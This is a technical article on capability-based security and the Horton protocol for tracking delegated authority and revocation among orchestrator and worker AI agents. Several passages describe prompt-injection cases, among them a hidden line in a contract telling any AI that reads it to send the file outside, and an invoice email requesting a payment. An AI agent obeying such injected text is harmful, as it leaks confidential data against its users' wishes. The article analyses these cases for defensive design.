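# Capability-based security and proxy wrappers for tracking delegated authority in multi-agent systems

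## Background on capabilities, delegation and wrappers

In capability-based security, a program can act on a resource, such as a file or a mailbox, only if it holds a capability, which is an unforgeable reference or token that both names the resource and permits its use. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) traces the model to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. A holder can pass a capability on, with narrower permissions if needed, which makes the approach attractive wherever one program hands part of its work to another, as happens constantly in systems of AI agents. A plain capability carries no record of who used it, so designers add that record with signed tokens or with wrappers, which are small programs that stand between a caller and a resource.

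Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise a confidential contract in a company's document store. The agent divides the task, which makes it an orchestrator. It writes the summary and gives the formatting to a second agent, a worker. The worker has to open the contract to match its headings and clause numbers, so it needs to read one file for perhaps a minute.

The user, the orchestrator and the worker are all principals, meaning parties (people, organisations or agents) that can hold authority and bear responsibility for its use. The store is the receiving component, which must decide whether to carry out each request. When the orchestrator passes access on to the worker, the orchestrator is the delegator and the worker is the delegate. The sequence of grants from user to orchestrator to worker is a delegation chain. The company wants the worker to be able to read the contract and access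 nothing else. If the contract later turns up where it shouldn't, the company also wants someone to be able to find out which agent sent it there.

In this literature, authority means the effects a principal can cause, directly or through others. Miller and Shapiro distinguish it from permission, which covers only what a program can access directly. For example, if the orchestrator pasted the whole contract into a message, the worker would have the authority to read it without any permission on the file, and the store's records would contain nothing about the worker.

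### Access control lists and ambient authority

Most operating systems decide requests with an access control list, which records what each user may do to each file. A program has the permissions of the user who started it. If the orchestrator and the worker both run under the user's account, the store lets both of them open the contract, and also the payroll folder, the board minutes and whatever else that user can open. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The program presents no credential for a particular file, and its request succeeds or fails depending on whose account it runs under.

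Solitaire is the stock example of a program with more authority than it needs. The game uses a window, the mouse and perhaps a file for high scores, but an ordinary operating system is designed to let it do anything its user can do. *The Heart of Spritely*, a technical paper from the Spritely Institute, points out that the game could therefore read the user's love letters, upload their banking details or lock their files for ransom.

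Miller and Shapiro have a subtler example, with two Unix commands that do the same job. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` hands the copying program two names. Since the user might name any of her files, `cp` has to be able to open all of them. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files first and hands over the open files, and those are all the authority that `cat` needs for the job. (Unix gives `cat` the rest of the user's authority anyway, which is their complaint.)

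The orchestrator faces much the same choice. It can send the worker a file name and let the worker run under the user's account, or it can send an open reference to the contract. The open reference is a capability. Where a language or runtime stops programs from forging references, an ordinary object reference can serve as a capability, called an object capability. Object capabilities can be passed only along existing connections, so the orchestrator must already hold references to both the worker and the contract before it can give the worker the contract reference.

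This doesn't require an administrator. With an access control list, someone with the right to edit the contract's list would have to add the worker to it. Miller and colleagues observe that in practice these lists name user accounts, because it is hard to keep a list up to date with programs that constantly appear and vanish, so they are a poor fit for a worker that exists for a minute. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that works on identity standards, says that when the person who can edit the list is away, people are likely to share their login credentials instead, which gives away all the access those credentials provide.

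Capabilities also make it easy to narrow access before passing it on, which is called attenuation. In the conference talk *Expressing Security Constraints using capabilities*, Miller makes a read-only file by building a new object that has only the original's methods for reading and for getting the length. Whoever receives the new object can't write to the file, because there is no write method to call. The orchestrator could make the contract read-only in the same way before giving it to the worker.

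### The confused deputy

Ambient authority causes a more specific problem when a program works for two parties at once. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because its licence covered every file in SYSX.

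Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works. The compiler can't refuse to write in other people's directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse to write in SYSX either, because someone may have a legitimate right to put output there. A check for BILL alone would miss other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler state whose authority it was using, but then found that some programs needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen boolean operators.

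The compiler was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of a party that lacked that authority. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass in another for the debugging file. The user could not damage BILL this way without passing in a capability for it, which the user doesn't have. The compiler would not need to check file names because it would receive capabilities instead.

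Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content an agent reads to redirect the agent, puts AI agents in roughly the compiler's position. Say the other side in the deal has added a line to the contract telling any AI that reads it to send the file to an outside address. The orchestrator reads that line in the same stream of text as the user's request, and it can also use the user's mail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats this as a variant of the confused deputy and traces a similar case. A user gives an orchestrator read-only authority to summarise invoices from an inbox, where one message asks for a payment. The orchestrator hands that request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the tool at the end carries out the request because the credential is valid.

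They also argue that under a strict object-capability discipline the confused deputy cannot arise, because untrusted content has no channel through which to borrow authority. This seems right for the worker, which can't follow the hidden line's instruction to send an email if all it holds is a read-only reference to the contract. It seems too strong for the orchestrator. An agent that holds the contract and a mail capability, both for good reasons, can still send mail because of something it read in the contract. In Hardy's imagined compiler, fixed code decided which capability to use for each job, whereas a language model chooses partly based on the text it reads. Capabilities therefore limit what an injected instruction can reach, but they don't make the agent any better at ignoring it.

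### Limits without names, names without limits

Things will still go wrong, and access control lists have the advantage when someone needs to find out who was responsible. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) distinguishes proactive control, which limits damage in advance, from reactive control, which finds the party behind an abuse and suspends its access. Its example of a system that needs both is a wiki, which can risk letting strangers edit its pages because they can only read the page history. If one of them posts abuse, someone restores the page and suspends that person.

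An access control list works well for reactive control because the store checks the user's name on every request and can log it. Its weakness is that a program such as Solitaire runs with all the user's rights. Capabilities limit each program, but programs use them anonymously. The store carries out a request because the caller holds the right reference, and it has no name to log. In the 2007 paper, Miller and colleagues said that nobody had yet refuted this criticism of object capabilities, unlike many older ones, and that it had led some people to give up the benefits of capabilities altogether.

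In an earlier draft of the same paper, which went online a year later, Miller, Donnelley and Karp (2008) remark that access control list systems don't make the full chain of responsibility available either. When both agents use the user's account, the store's log has the user's name on every line, whichever agent made the request. Giving each agent its own account distinguishes the agents but can leave out the user. Surapani and colleagues describe chains in which the last agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but no longer identifies the user. The company in the example wants a log line that amounts to "the worker, with access from the orchestrator, for the user", and neither approach produces it unaided.

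### Three simple wrappers

Object capabilities do leave room for a repair. A program that holds a reference to the contract normally can't tell whether it leads straight to the contract or to a small program that passes requests along. The simplest such program is a logging forwarder:

```
def logging_forwarder(name, target, log):
    def forward(request):
        log.append(name, request)
        return target(request)
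    return forward
```

The store creates a forwarder with the name "orchestrator" and the contract as its target, and gives it to the orchestrator in place of the contract. The store's log now records every request. The caller can't supply a false name because the store chose it.

The Spritely paper includes a working example of a wrapper that logs its use and can be revoked. Lauren, who runs a community newspaper, gives her colleague Robert such a wrapper around her blog's administration tools. Robert changes the title of one of her articles. Lauren notices the change, finds his name in the log, and revokes his access until they have talked about it.

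That switch comes from a second pattern, the caretaker, a forwarder that its creator can turn off. Miller and Shapiro credit the pattern to Redell's 1974 thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, on the conflict between distributing access freely and revoking it later.

```
def caretaker(target):
    enabled = true
    def forward(request):
        if not enabled: fail("revoked")
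        return target(request)
    def revoke():
        enabled = false      # the same variable that forward reads
    return forward, revoke
```

The creator gives away `forward` and keeps `revoke`. Revocation means ending authority already granted. Here, the delegate keeps its reference, but the reference no longer works. Several researchers had argued that capability systems can't revoke access. Miller and Shapiro answer that these systems can't revoke permission but can revoke authority. The delegate only ever had permission to use the forwarder, not the contract, and it keeps that permission after revocation.

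They acknowledge that the same fact has a drawback. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. That list would omit any delegate behind a caretaker, so it becomes less useful as people delegate more carefully.

Both wrappers also leak direct references. Suppose the store gives the orchestrator a forwarder for a whole folder, and the orchestrator asks the folder to open the contract. The folder returns a reference to the contract, and the forwarder passes it back unwrapped. The orchestrator then uses the contract directly, so the log shows one "open" and no reads, and turning off the folder's forwarder doesn't remove the orchestrator's access to the contract. Miller and Shapiro acknowledge in a footnote that their simple caretaker depends on the object behind it never giving clients direct access to itself.

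A membrane does away with that assumption. It wraps whatever passes through it, in both directions. This sketch follows Miller's talk:

```
def membrane(target):
    enabled = true
    def wrap(x):
        if x is plain data: return x
        def wrapper(args):
            if not enabled: fail("revoked")
            return wrap(x(each of args, wrapped))
        return wrapper
    def revoke():
        enabled = false
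    return wrap(target), revoke
```

Text and numbers go through unchanged, but each object reference comes out in its own wrapper. All the wrappers share one switch, so a single call to `revoke` cuts off the folder, the contract and anything else that the orchestrator reached through them. Adding a log entry next to the `enabled` check would also record every call. Revoking access cannot take back data that has already gone through, such as the text of the contract, because the recipient has a copy.

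### Whose name goes in the log

Up to this point the orchestrator has used its own forwarder. Now it gives that forwarder to the worker, which is the easiest thing in the world to do with a capability. Say the forwarder allows sharing as well as reading, the orchestrator hasn't bothered to attenuate it, and the worker falls for the hidden line in the contract. The store's log then looks like this:

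```
09:14:02   orchestrator   read    contract
09:14:31   orchestrator   read    contract
09:14:33   orchestrator   share   contract, outside address
```

The orchestrator made the first request and the worker made the other two. You can't tell this from the log, because the forwarder always records the name the store gave it at the start, no matter which agent calls it.

The Spritely Institute defends this as a feature. Robert may share his wrapper with anyone he likes, and Lauren will hold him responsible for what they do with it. In the paper's example, Robert arranges before leaving on holiday for a pupil at the local school to write an article and for her teacher to approve it. The teacher's approval publishes the article through Robert's wrapper. Lauren sees his name in the log and writes to ask why he is working when he promised not to.

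She has asked the right person, and he can explain. This works among a few people who know each other, but less well if the worker belongs to another company and the contract has leaked. The store's operator would like to cut off the worker and keep the orchestrator, but can only cut off both. The orchestrator is also blamed for a request it never made, although it did delegate more authority than the job needed and is arguably responsible for that.

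The orchestrator could instead put a second forwarder around the first, with the worker's name on it, and give the worker that one. A request then takes this path:

```
worker -> orchestrator's forwarder -> store's forwarder -> contract
```

The orchestrator's log now includes the worker's name, but the store's log still has only the orchestrator's. To learn about the worker, the store's operator has to ask for the orchestrator's log and trust it, even though whoever runs the orchestrator has an obvious motive to blame the worker for the orchestrator's mistakes.

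Forwarding also makes access depend on every forwarder in the path. The worker can read only while the orchestrator's forwarder is running, even if the orchestrator finished its part long ago. If the worker brings in a third agent, the path gains another forwarder. Each party on the path can see, change or drop the confidential text. Even if every party is honest, a path of five forwarders that fail independently and each work 99% of the time delivers only about 95% of calls.

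Revoking a forwarder also cuts off everyone further down the path. *Capability Myths Demolished* gives an example in which Bob passes Ted a revocable forwarder that Alice made, and both lose access when Alice turns it off. This is often what Alice wants, but it also means that nobody can remove a party in the middle of the path and keep the ones after it. The paper cites Karger's suggestion that a system could speed up calls through a long chain of revokers by remembering where the chain ends and going there directly, and notes that two capability operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, do this. The shortcut is little help for accountability, because a logging forwarder does not record calls that skip it.

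The orchestrator needs a way to ask the store for a separate connection in the worker's name. Miller and colleagues say in the draft of the Horton paper that the logging forwarder and the caretaker offer no way to ask. The reply is harder to design than the request, because the obvious route for a new forwarder with the worker's name on it runs through the orchestrator. A dishonest orchestrator could keep the forwarder and act as the worker, or pass the worker a fake. In Horton, the protocol described in that paper, the resource's owner creates the new connection and wraps it so that only the intended recipient can open it. Horton thus addresses a general problem in delegation between separate parties, which is how to give a new connection the right name when the parties do not trust each other.

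## Horton: proxies and stubs that record who is responsible

Miller and colleagues presented Horton (Higher-Order Responsibility Tracking of Objects in Networks) at a computer security workshop in August 2007. Their paper traces one line of code, `b.foo(c)`, in which Alice's object A sends the message "foo" to Bob's object B, along with a reference to Carol's object C. With plain references, Carol couldn't tell Bob's later requests from Alice's.

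Alice, Bob and Carol don't trust each other. Each wants a record of what the others did and a way to cut any of them off. They also want to leave A, B and C unchanged, since ordinary application code shouldn't have to handle record-keeping or revocation.

The paper isn't about AI agents, so the following match with the contract example is only an illustration:

| In the paper | In the contract example |
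|---|---|
| Alice and her object A | the orchestrator and its code |
| Bob and his object B | the worker and its formatting code |
| Carol and her object C | the document store and the contract |
| `b.foo(c)` | `worker.format(contract)` |

Horton puts a pair of wrappers on every connection between two parties. The proxy stands on the caller's side, and the stub stands on the side of the object called. Each wrapper carries the name of the party at the other end. The orchestrator starts with two such connections, and the protocol has to produce a third:

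```
orchestrator's code -> [proxy: worker] => [stub: orchestrator] -> worker's code
orchestrator's code -> [proxy: store]  => [stub: orchestrator] -> contract

worker's code       -> [proxy: store]  => [stub: worker]       -> contract   (new)
```

The double arrow marks the point where a message passes from one party to another. Each proxy names the party to blame if the service turns out badly, and each stub names the party to blame for bad requests. The orchestrator can stop using the worker by shutting off its proxies that carry the worker's name. The worker can stop taking the orchestrator's requests by shutting off its stubs that carry the orchestrator's name.

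### Identities as sealers and unsealers

The names on the wrappers are useful only if nobody else can use them. Horton therefore gives each party two objects, a public one called Who and a private one called Be. The worker's Who has a `seal` operation, which puts something in an opaque box, and its Be has the matching `unseal` operation. The worker shares its Who freely but keeps its Be private, so anyone can seal a box for the worker, but only the worker can open it. Miller and colleagues compare this to cryptography, where a public key identifies whoever knows the matching private key.

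Morris proposed the sealer/unsealer pattern in 1973. It resembles public-key encryption but, as the Spritely Institute's *Sealers* notes, works without cryptography. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) builds it from a private table. To seal a value, the program creates a fresh token, records the token and value together in the table, and returns the token. The unsealer looks up the token to retrieve the value. Anyone else with the token can pass it around but can't learn anything from it.

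Swasey and colleagues also wrote a formal specification for the pattern and proved, with the proof checker Coq, that their implementation satisfies it. Under this specification, the unsealer returns a value only if the box came from the matching sealer, and that value is the one that was sealed in the box. They also proved that a program can give its sealed boxes to untrusted code without exposing their contents.

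Another common sealer implementation can leak a box's contents when calls overlap. The boxes and the unsealer share a storage slot. To open a box, the unsealer empties the slot and calls the box, which writes its contents into the slot for the unsealer to read. Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, checked this design with a tool that explores every reachable state of a small model. They found no problem when calls happened one at a time. When calls overlapped, an attacker could call the unsealer with a worthless box while someone else called the real one, and receive the real one's contents. They reproduced the attack with two processes written in part of E, a programming language built around object capabilities. In their repair, each box also writes a reference to itself into the slot, and the unsealer checks that this is the box it called. Horton depends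 on working sealers, so anyone who builds a distributed version should check which implementation they have.

Sealing controls who can open a box but doesn't show who filled it. Anyone with the worker's Who can seal things for the worker, including the orchestrator.

### The introduction, step by step

The orchestrator's code now runs `worker.format(contract)`. Both names refer to proxies, although the code doesn't need to know that. The following sketch simplifies the paper's E code and handles a single argument, which must itself be a proxy:

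```
def make_proxy(provider, stub):            # provider: whom to blame for bad service
    def proxy(method, arg):
        arg_stub, arg_provider = look_inside(arg)
        gift = arg_stub.intro(provider)
        log("I ask", provider, method)
        return stub.deliver(method, gift, arg_provider)
    return proxy

def make_stub(me, caller, target):         # caller: whom to blame for bad requests
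    def intro(newcomer):
        new_stub = make_stub(me, newcomer, target)
        log(caller, "introduces", newcomer)
        return wrap(new_stub, newcomer, me)
    def deliver(method, gift, arg_provider):
        new_stub = unwrap(gift, arg_provider, me)
        new_proxy = make_proxy(arg_provider, new_stub)
        log(caller, "asks me", method)
        return target(method, new_proxy)
    return intro, deliver
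```

The orchestrator's proxy for the worker intercepts the call. In E the proxy doesn't need a `format` method, because a catch-all clause receives the name and arguments of any call the proxy has no method for. Scala is stricter about types, so the Scala version documented in Terse Systems' *Responsibility Tracking (Horton)* needs some extra code for each kind of object that a proxy can stand for.

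The argument is the orchestrator's own proxy for the contract. The proxy looks inside this contract proxy and finds the store's stub and the store's Who. If it forwarded the argument unchanged, the worker's requests would go through the orchestrator and reach the store in the orchestrator's name.

The code printed in the paper does this lookup with an ordinary method, `getGuts`, so any application code that holds a proxy could call it, get the stub and make requests that the proxy doesn't log. Miller and colleagues say their real implementation uses a protected lookup instead. In the Scala version, each party keeps a table that maps its proxies to the stubs behind them, and only that party's own Horton code can read it.

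The orchestrator's first message to another party is `intro`, which it sends to the store's existing stub with the worker's Who as the argument. In Miller and colleagues' paraphrase, Alice tells Carol that she would like to share her access to C with Bob and asks for a stub that he can use.

The store creates the new stub and puts the worker's name on it. It can log that the orchestrator introduced the worker, and it can also refuse the introduction. Otherwise, it wraps the stub so that only the worker can unwrap it, and returns the wrapped stub to the orchestrator. Miller and colleagues call this gift-wrapping.

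The orchestrator now holds a gift it can't open. It logs that it is asking the worker to format something, and sends the worker's stub a `deliver` message containing the method name `format`, the gift and the store's Who.

The worker's stub unwraps the gift, gets the store's new stub, and builds a proxy around it, labeled with the store's name. It logs the orchestrator's request, then calls the worker's formatting code with the new proxy as the argument. The formatting code receives something that behaves like the contract, just as if Horton weren't there.

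The orchestrator doesn't have to do this. It could share its own stub for the contract with the worker, but the store would then attribute the worker's actions to the orchestrator. Horton lets the orchestrator avoid being blamed for them, so an orchestrator that trusts its workers less has more reason to use it.

### Three ways to wrap the new stub

Most of the difficulty is in `wrap` and `unwrap`, because the new stub has to reach the worker through an orchestrator that may be dishonest.

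Suppose the store's `wrap` returns the stub unchanged. The orchestrator then has a working stub with the worker's name on it and can use it to share the contract with an outside address. The store's log will list the worker as responsible. Miller and colleagues call this attack "Alice frames Bob" on the page where they published their code. This would be worse than the misplaced blame with plain forwarders, because the worker had no part in the request.

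Sealing the new stub in a box with the worker's Who prevents the orchestrator from using the stub, but the orchestrator can still replace the box. It can write a fake stub that returns a doctored contract, seal that with the worker's Who, and send it to the worker together with the store's genuine Who. The worker can open the box because it was sealed for the worker, and it puts the store's name on the proxy. When the clause numbers come out wrong, the worker records the store as responsible in its log. Miller and colleagues call this "Alice frames Carol".

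So the worker needs to know that the stub really came from the store. In Horton's actual design, the gift contains a function through which the worker can collect the stub, and the worker supplies a return address that only the store can open:

```
def wrap(new_stub, recipient, me):         # runs at the store
    def provide(fill_box):
        fill = me.unseal(fill_box)
        fill(new_stub)
    return recipient.seal(provide)

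def unwrap(gift, provider, me):            # runs at the worker
    provide = me.unseal(gift)
    result = nothing
    def fill(stub):
        result = stub                      # the same variable that unwrap returns
    provide(provider.seal(fill))
    return result
```

The store creates a function called `provide` and seals it in a box for the worker. This box is the gift. The worker opens it and takes out `provide`, but so far only the orchestrator has told it that the function came from the store. The worker creates an empty variable, `result`, and a function called `fill` that can put a stub there. It seals `fill` in a box for the store and calls `provide` with that box. The store's code opens the box and calls `fill` with the new stub. The worker then finds the stub in `result`.

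The orchestrator can't frame the worker because it can't open the gift to get at `provide`. It could instead leave the gift alone and lie about whose it is, by sending its own Who in place of the store's. The worker would then seal `fill` for the orchestrator. But the `provide` function in the gift still belongs to the store, so the worker's call goes to the store, which can't open a box sealed for the orchestrator and so never releases the stub.

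An attempt by the orchestrator to frame the store fails slightly later. The orchestrator can write its own `provide` function and seal it for the worker, and the worker will call it. But the call gives the orchestrator only a box sealed for the store. The orchestrator can't open the box to get `fill`, so it can't put a fake stub in `result`, which stays empty.

The orchestrator could pass that box on to the store and have the store open it, because the store's `provide` functions open any box sealed for the store. The orchestrator doesn't have the `provide` function meant for the worker, but it can ask the store to introduce it to the contract a second time, open that gift, and pass the worker's box to the `provide` function inside. The store would then send the worker a genuine stub with the orchestrator's name on it. The worker would have real access to the contract, but the store would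 blame the orchestrator for how the worker used it.

Miller and colleagues count it as a feature that Alice can take the blame in ways like this, since a party may want to delegate authority while keeping full responsibility for its use. A company that sells a finished summary, for example, might well prefer to answer for its subcontractors. Miller and colleagues list two ways to do this. The first, which they say has problems, puts Bob and Carol in direct contact while both still blame Alice. The second avoids those problems but, in a simple distributed implementation, leaves Alice between Bob and Carol.

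### The resulting logs

Terse Systems' *Responsibility Tracking in Ocaps* (2018) includes the output of a complete run of the Scala version. Alice's object calls `foo` on Bob's object and passes Carol's object, and then Bob's object calls a method named `hi` on Carol's. Rearranged into columns, the logs look like this:

```
log kept by    other party    event
Alice          to Bob         foo
Carol          from Alice     introduce Bob
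Bob            from Alice     foo
Bob            to Carol       hi
Carol          from Bob       introduce Carol
Carol          from Bob       hi
```

Alice and Bob each have a record of the `foo` request, and Bob and Carol each have a record of `hi`. Alice's log contains nothing about `hi`, because that call went straight from Bob to Carol.

The fifth line, where Carol is introduced to herself, comes from a shortcut in the demonstration. The Scala version of `deliver` always expects one reference as an argument, but `hi` doesn't take any, so Bob's proxy passes itself, which triggers an introduction. This is harmless, but it shows that Horton logs an introduction whenever code passes a reference, whether or not anyone meant to delegate anything. In a busy system, the person reading the log would have to pick out the introductions that matter.

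If the user, the orchestrator and the worker all connect through Horton, the store's log of the contract leak could look like this:

```
09:13:58   user           introduce   orchestrator
09:14:02   orchestrator   read        contract
09:14:30   orchestrator   introduce   worker
09:14:31   worker         read        contract
09:14:33   worker         share       contract, outside address
```

Here, unlike with the forwarder's log, the company can see that the worker shared the contract and that the worker got its access from the orchestrator, which got its own from the user. The store's operator can now shut off the worker's stubs and leave the orchestrator's alone. Miller and colleagues describe this in their draft as making the full chain of responsibility available.

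Whoever implements the store has to record who introduced each worker, because the new stub in the published code records the worker's name but not the introducer's. If two orchestrators introduced the same worker to the same contract, the store would have two stubs with that worker's name, and a log containing only the name couldn't show which orchestrator's grant the worker had used. Adding the introducer's name to each stub would fix this.

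### From old connections to new ones

Object-capability programs create connections all the time, so Horton has to handle every introduction correctly. Miller and colleagues argue by induction that if Horton assigns responsibility sensibly for the connections from orchestrator to worker and from orchestrator to store, it should also do so for the new connection from worker to store. The same argument then applies to later introductions that use the new connection.

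The Horton paper doesn't define "sensibly", but the attacks it rules out suggest a two-part definition. A stub with someone's name on it should accept requests only from that party or from others that party gave access to. A proxy with someone's name on it should lead only to something that party supplied.

This exchange satisfies both parts of the definition. The store creates the new stub and releases it only through `provide`. Since `provide` is in a box sealed for the worker, only the worker can start the release, and it chooses where the stub goes. Requests through the new stub therefore come from the worker or from someone the worker gave access to. Only the store can open the box containing `fill`, so whatever ends up in the worker's `result` came from the store.

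Parties can still mislead themselves about whom to blame. The worker, for example, controls its own Horton code and could put any name on its own proxies. Miller and colleagues accept this because a false name there would mislead only the worker.

The argument also assumes that the two identities are genuine, but the store learned the worker's identity from the orchestrator, which could have made it up. The orchestrator could create a new Who and Be, present the Who as belonging to a worker, and keep the Be. The store would then put the invented worker's name on a stub that the orchestrator can use. The sealing still works as designed, because only the holder of the Be, here the orchestrator, can open the gift.

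Miller and colleagues address this with a rule for when blame moves. While the store knows the worker only through the orchestrator, it should hold the orchestrator responsible for what the worker does. Once it has learned from another source that the worker is independent of the orchestrator, it can blame the worker itself. If the store's evidence is good, an invented worker would never pass as independent. The draft adds that before the store learns of a worker's independence, it wouldn't matter if the orchestrator could frame the worker, since the store would blame the orchestrator anyway.

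The same rule protects the worker. If the orchestrator invents a document store and introduces it to the worker, the worker should blame the orchestrator for bad documents until it has independent reasons to think the store is a separate party.

Miller returned to this in 2025, in the mailing-list discussion that began with Shapiro's *A thought on principals*. He lists three kinds of misbehaviour for which Horton assigns responsibility. The called object can misbehave, and so can the caller, which he thinks is the only case most people consider. The third case involves the introducer, whom the caller and the called object can each hold responsible for the other's conduct. He adds that this applies recursively through chains of introductions.

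Suppose the worker brings in a third agent to check the clause numbers. The worker now plays Alice's part. It calls `intro` on the stub that the store made for it, passing the checker's Who, and the store makes a stub labeled with the checker's name. If the checker misuses the contract and the store has no independent knowledge of the checker, the store holds the worker responsible. If the store knows the worker only through the orchestrator, it holds the orchestrator responsible.

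In the code, `intro` gives the new stub the same target as the old one, so the path doesn't get longer with each introduction. The checker's stub leads directly to the contract without passing through the worker's or the orchestrator's. The store can therefore remove the orchestrator and keep the worker and the checker, which nested forwarders don't allow. To remove all of them, it has to find the others in its record of introductions and shut off their stubs as well.

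An induction also needs a base case, and Miller and colleagues say in the draft that Horton does not provide one. Someone has to connect the orchestrator to the worker and the store by other means. In the Scala demonstration, the main program itself creates all three parties and delivers the first two gifts to Alice. That works within a single program, but separate companies would need a trustworthy way to exchange their first identities.

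### How many messages it takes

One introduction takes four calls between the parties, not counting their replies:

| Call | From | To | Contents | Who can log what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `intro` | orchestrator | store | the worker's Who | the store: who introduced whom |
| `deliver` | orchestrator | worker | the method name, the gift and the store's Who | both: the request and the other party |
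| `provide` | worker | store | `fill`, sealed for the store | no log point in the published code |
| `fill` | store | worker | the new stub | no log point in the published code |

The lookup inside the contract proxy isn't in the table because it stays within the orchestrator. The count is correct only if sealing and unsealing also happen locally. Horton adds three calls, since `deliver` carries the original request, which the orchestrator would have had to send anyway. Each further reference adds another three, so a request with n references takes 3n + 1 calls, or seven for passing the worker two documents.

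The delay is larger than you would expect from the number of calls, because some calls have to wait for others. Suppose every message takes the same time to travel between any two parties. The orchestrator waits for the reply to `intro`, which takes two trips, and then sends `deliver`, which takes one. The worker then calls `provide`, and the store calls `fill` in return. These two calls take four more trips, and both have to finish before the formatting code can start. The worker therefore begins after seven trips, compared with one if the orchestrator had passed a bare reference.

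Horton makes these calls once per introduction. When the worker reads the contract, its proxy sends one `deliver` call straight to the store's stub. If the worker went through a forwarder at the orchestrator instead, each read would take two calls. For k reads, the forwarder needs 1 + 2k calls, including the one that hands it over, and Horton needs 4 + k, so Horton needs fewer calls after the third read. With Horton, the orchestrator also doesn't see the text on its way to the worker, and it can shut down once the introduction is complete.

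The store must be running and reachable during delegation, since it has to answer `intro` and `provide`. Miller and colleagues point out that Petmail and SPKI, a certificate scheme from 1999, avoid this requirement by letting Alice pass access to C on to Bob without involving Carol at the time. They left the problem of doing this with object capabilities alone, without explicit cryptography, to future work.

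## What Horton establishes and what it leaves to the receiving service

Horton guarantees that the store attributes every request that comes through a stub to the party it made the stub for, and that an orchestrator that introduces a worker to the store can't frame either of them. Both guarantees hold only if programs can't forge references, the sealers work, each party keeps its Be object private, and the connections that carry the introduction were already sound. Miller and colleagues support the guarantees with an informal argument in a short workshop paper, without a formal model or proof.

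The printed code also has a small gap. When the orchestrator tries to frame the store and fails, the worker's `result` variable stays empty. The worker's stub then builds a proxy around the empty value anyway, with the store's name on it. The formatting code's first call to that proxy will fail, and the worker may well blame the store for an outage. An implementer should reject an empty result before making the proxy. (Miller and colleagues simplified the code for explanation, so their full versions may already do this.)

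### Decisions at the hooks

As printed, the code accepts every introduction and carries out every request. Comments mark three places, labeled LA, LB and LC, where a party can add its own checks and logging:

| Hook | When it runs | Information available | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA | before a proxy sends a request | the provider's name and the method | whether to use this provider |
| LB | before a stub passes a request to its target | the caller's name, the method and the argument | whether to carry out the request |
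| LC | before a stub wraps a new stub for someone | the introducer's name and the newcomer's name | whether to allow the introduction |

The store makes its decisions at LB and LC. Horton gives it a reliable name at each point, but the store must decide whether the worker gets a stub at all, whether sharing the contract with an outside address is acceptable, and when to shut someone off.

The receiving service also decides what to log, which is easy to get wrong. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on reconstructing what AI agents did, shows that if every relevant record lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent broke the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, a store that logs `share` without the recipient's address can't later check whether an agent broke a rule against sharing outside the company.

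Checking names at LB differs from using an access control list because a party without a stub can't make a request, so the check can refuse access but not grant it.

### The worker gets the orchestrator's full access

When the store handles an introduction, it creates the worker's stub with this line:

```
new_stub = make_stub(me, newcomer, target)    # the orchestrator's own target
```

Horton logs the worker's requests separately from the orchestrator's, but both agents reach the same target with the same permissions. If the orchestrator can read and share the contract, so can the worker, even though it only needs to read it.

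The orchestrator could put a read-only wrapper around its own proxy and pass that to the worker. But the wrapper would run at the orchestrator, so the worker's requests would go through the orchestrator and reach the store in the orchestrator's name. To keep the worker's name in the log, the orchestrator has to ask the store for a narrower object first:

```
reader = contract.read_only()     # the store makes a narrower object
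worker.format(reader)             # Horton introduces the worker to it
```

This works only if the store offers something like `read_only`.

The store could instead enforce limits at LB, but a careless rule there can let the worker do more than the orchestrator. Suppose the store refuses requests to share files outside the company when the caller's name is "orchestrator". The worker's stub has a different name, so the worker can share the contract with anyone. To avoid this, the store should attach the limit to the stub and copy it to every stub derived from that one, or narrow the target before giving anyone access.

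In Karp's *We have to be careful about our terms* (2025), a mailing-list discussion, Miller distinguishes delegating permission from delegating authority and says that Horton delegates only authority, along with responsibility. The orchestrator keeps its own stub, which is its permission, and the worker receives a different stub with the same effects. Miller worries that security professionals who miss this distinction will interpret "least privilege" as least permission. Horton illustrates the danger, since the worker has no permission on the orchestrator's stub but can still do everything the orchestrator can.

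### Selective revocation

The worker's stub leads directly to the contract, so it keeps working after the store shuts off the orchestrator's stub. The store can therefore revoke access selectively, removing one party while keeping others further along the delegation chain.

Sometimes the store will want to remove everyone the orchestrator brought in. Nothing in the printed code lets it find them, and the printed stub doesn't even have an off switch. Both are easy to add:

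```
def intro(newcomer):
    new_stub = make_stub(me, newcomer, target)
    introduced.append(new_stub)               # a list kept for this stub
    return wrap(new_stub, newcomer, me)

def shut_off(include_introduced):             # only the store can call this
    enabled = false                           # checked at LB
    if include_introduced:
        for stub in introduced: stub.shut_off(true)
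```

The store should add the stub to the list during the introduction rather than at its first use. In the printed code a gift never expires, so the worker could first open it a week after the store shut off the orchestrator. If the store listed stubs only after their first use, it would miss this one.

Keeping a list for each stub also helps when two orchestrators have introduced the same worker. The store can end just one of the jobs by starting from the orchestrator behind it, whereas shutting off every stub with the worker's name would end both.

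The better kind of revocation depends on why the orchestrator is being removed. If the company is replacing it halfway through a job, the worker should be able to finish. If an attacker took over the orchestrator at nine o'clock, any worker it introduced after that could be working for the attacker.

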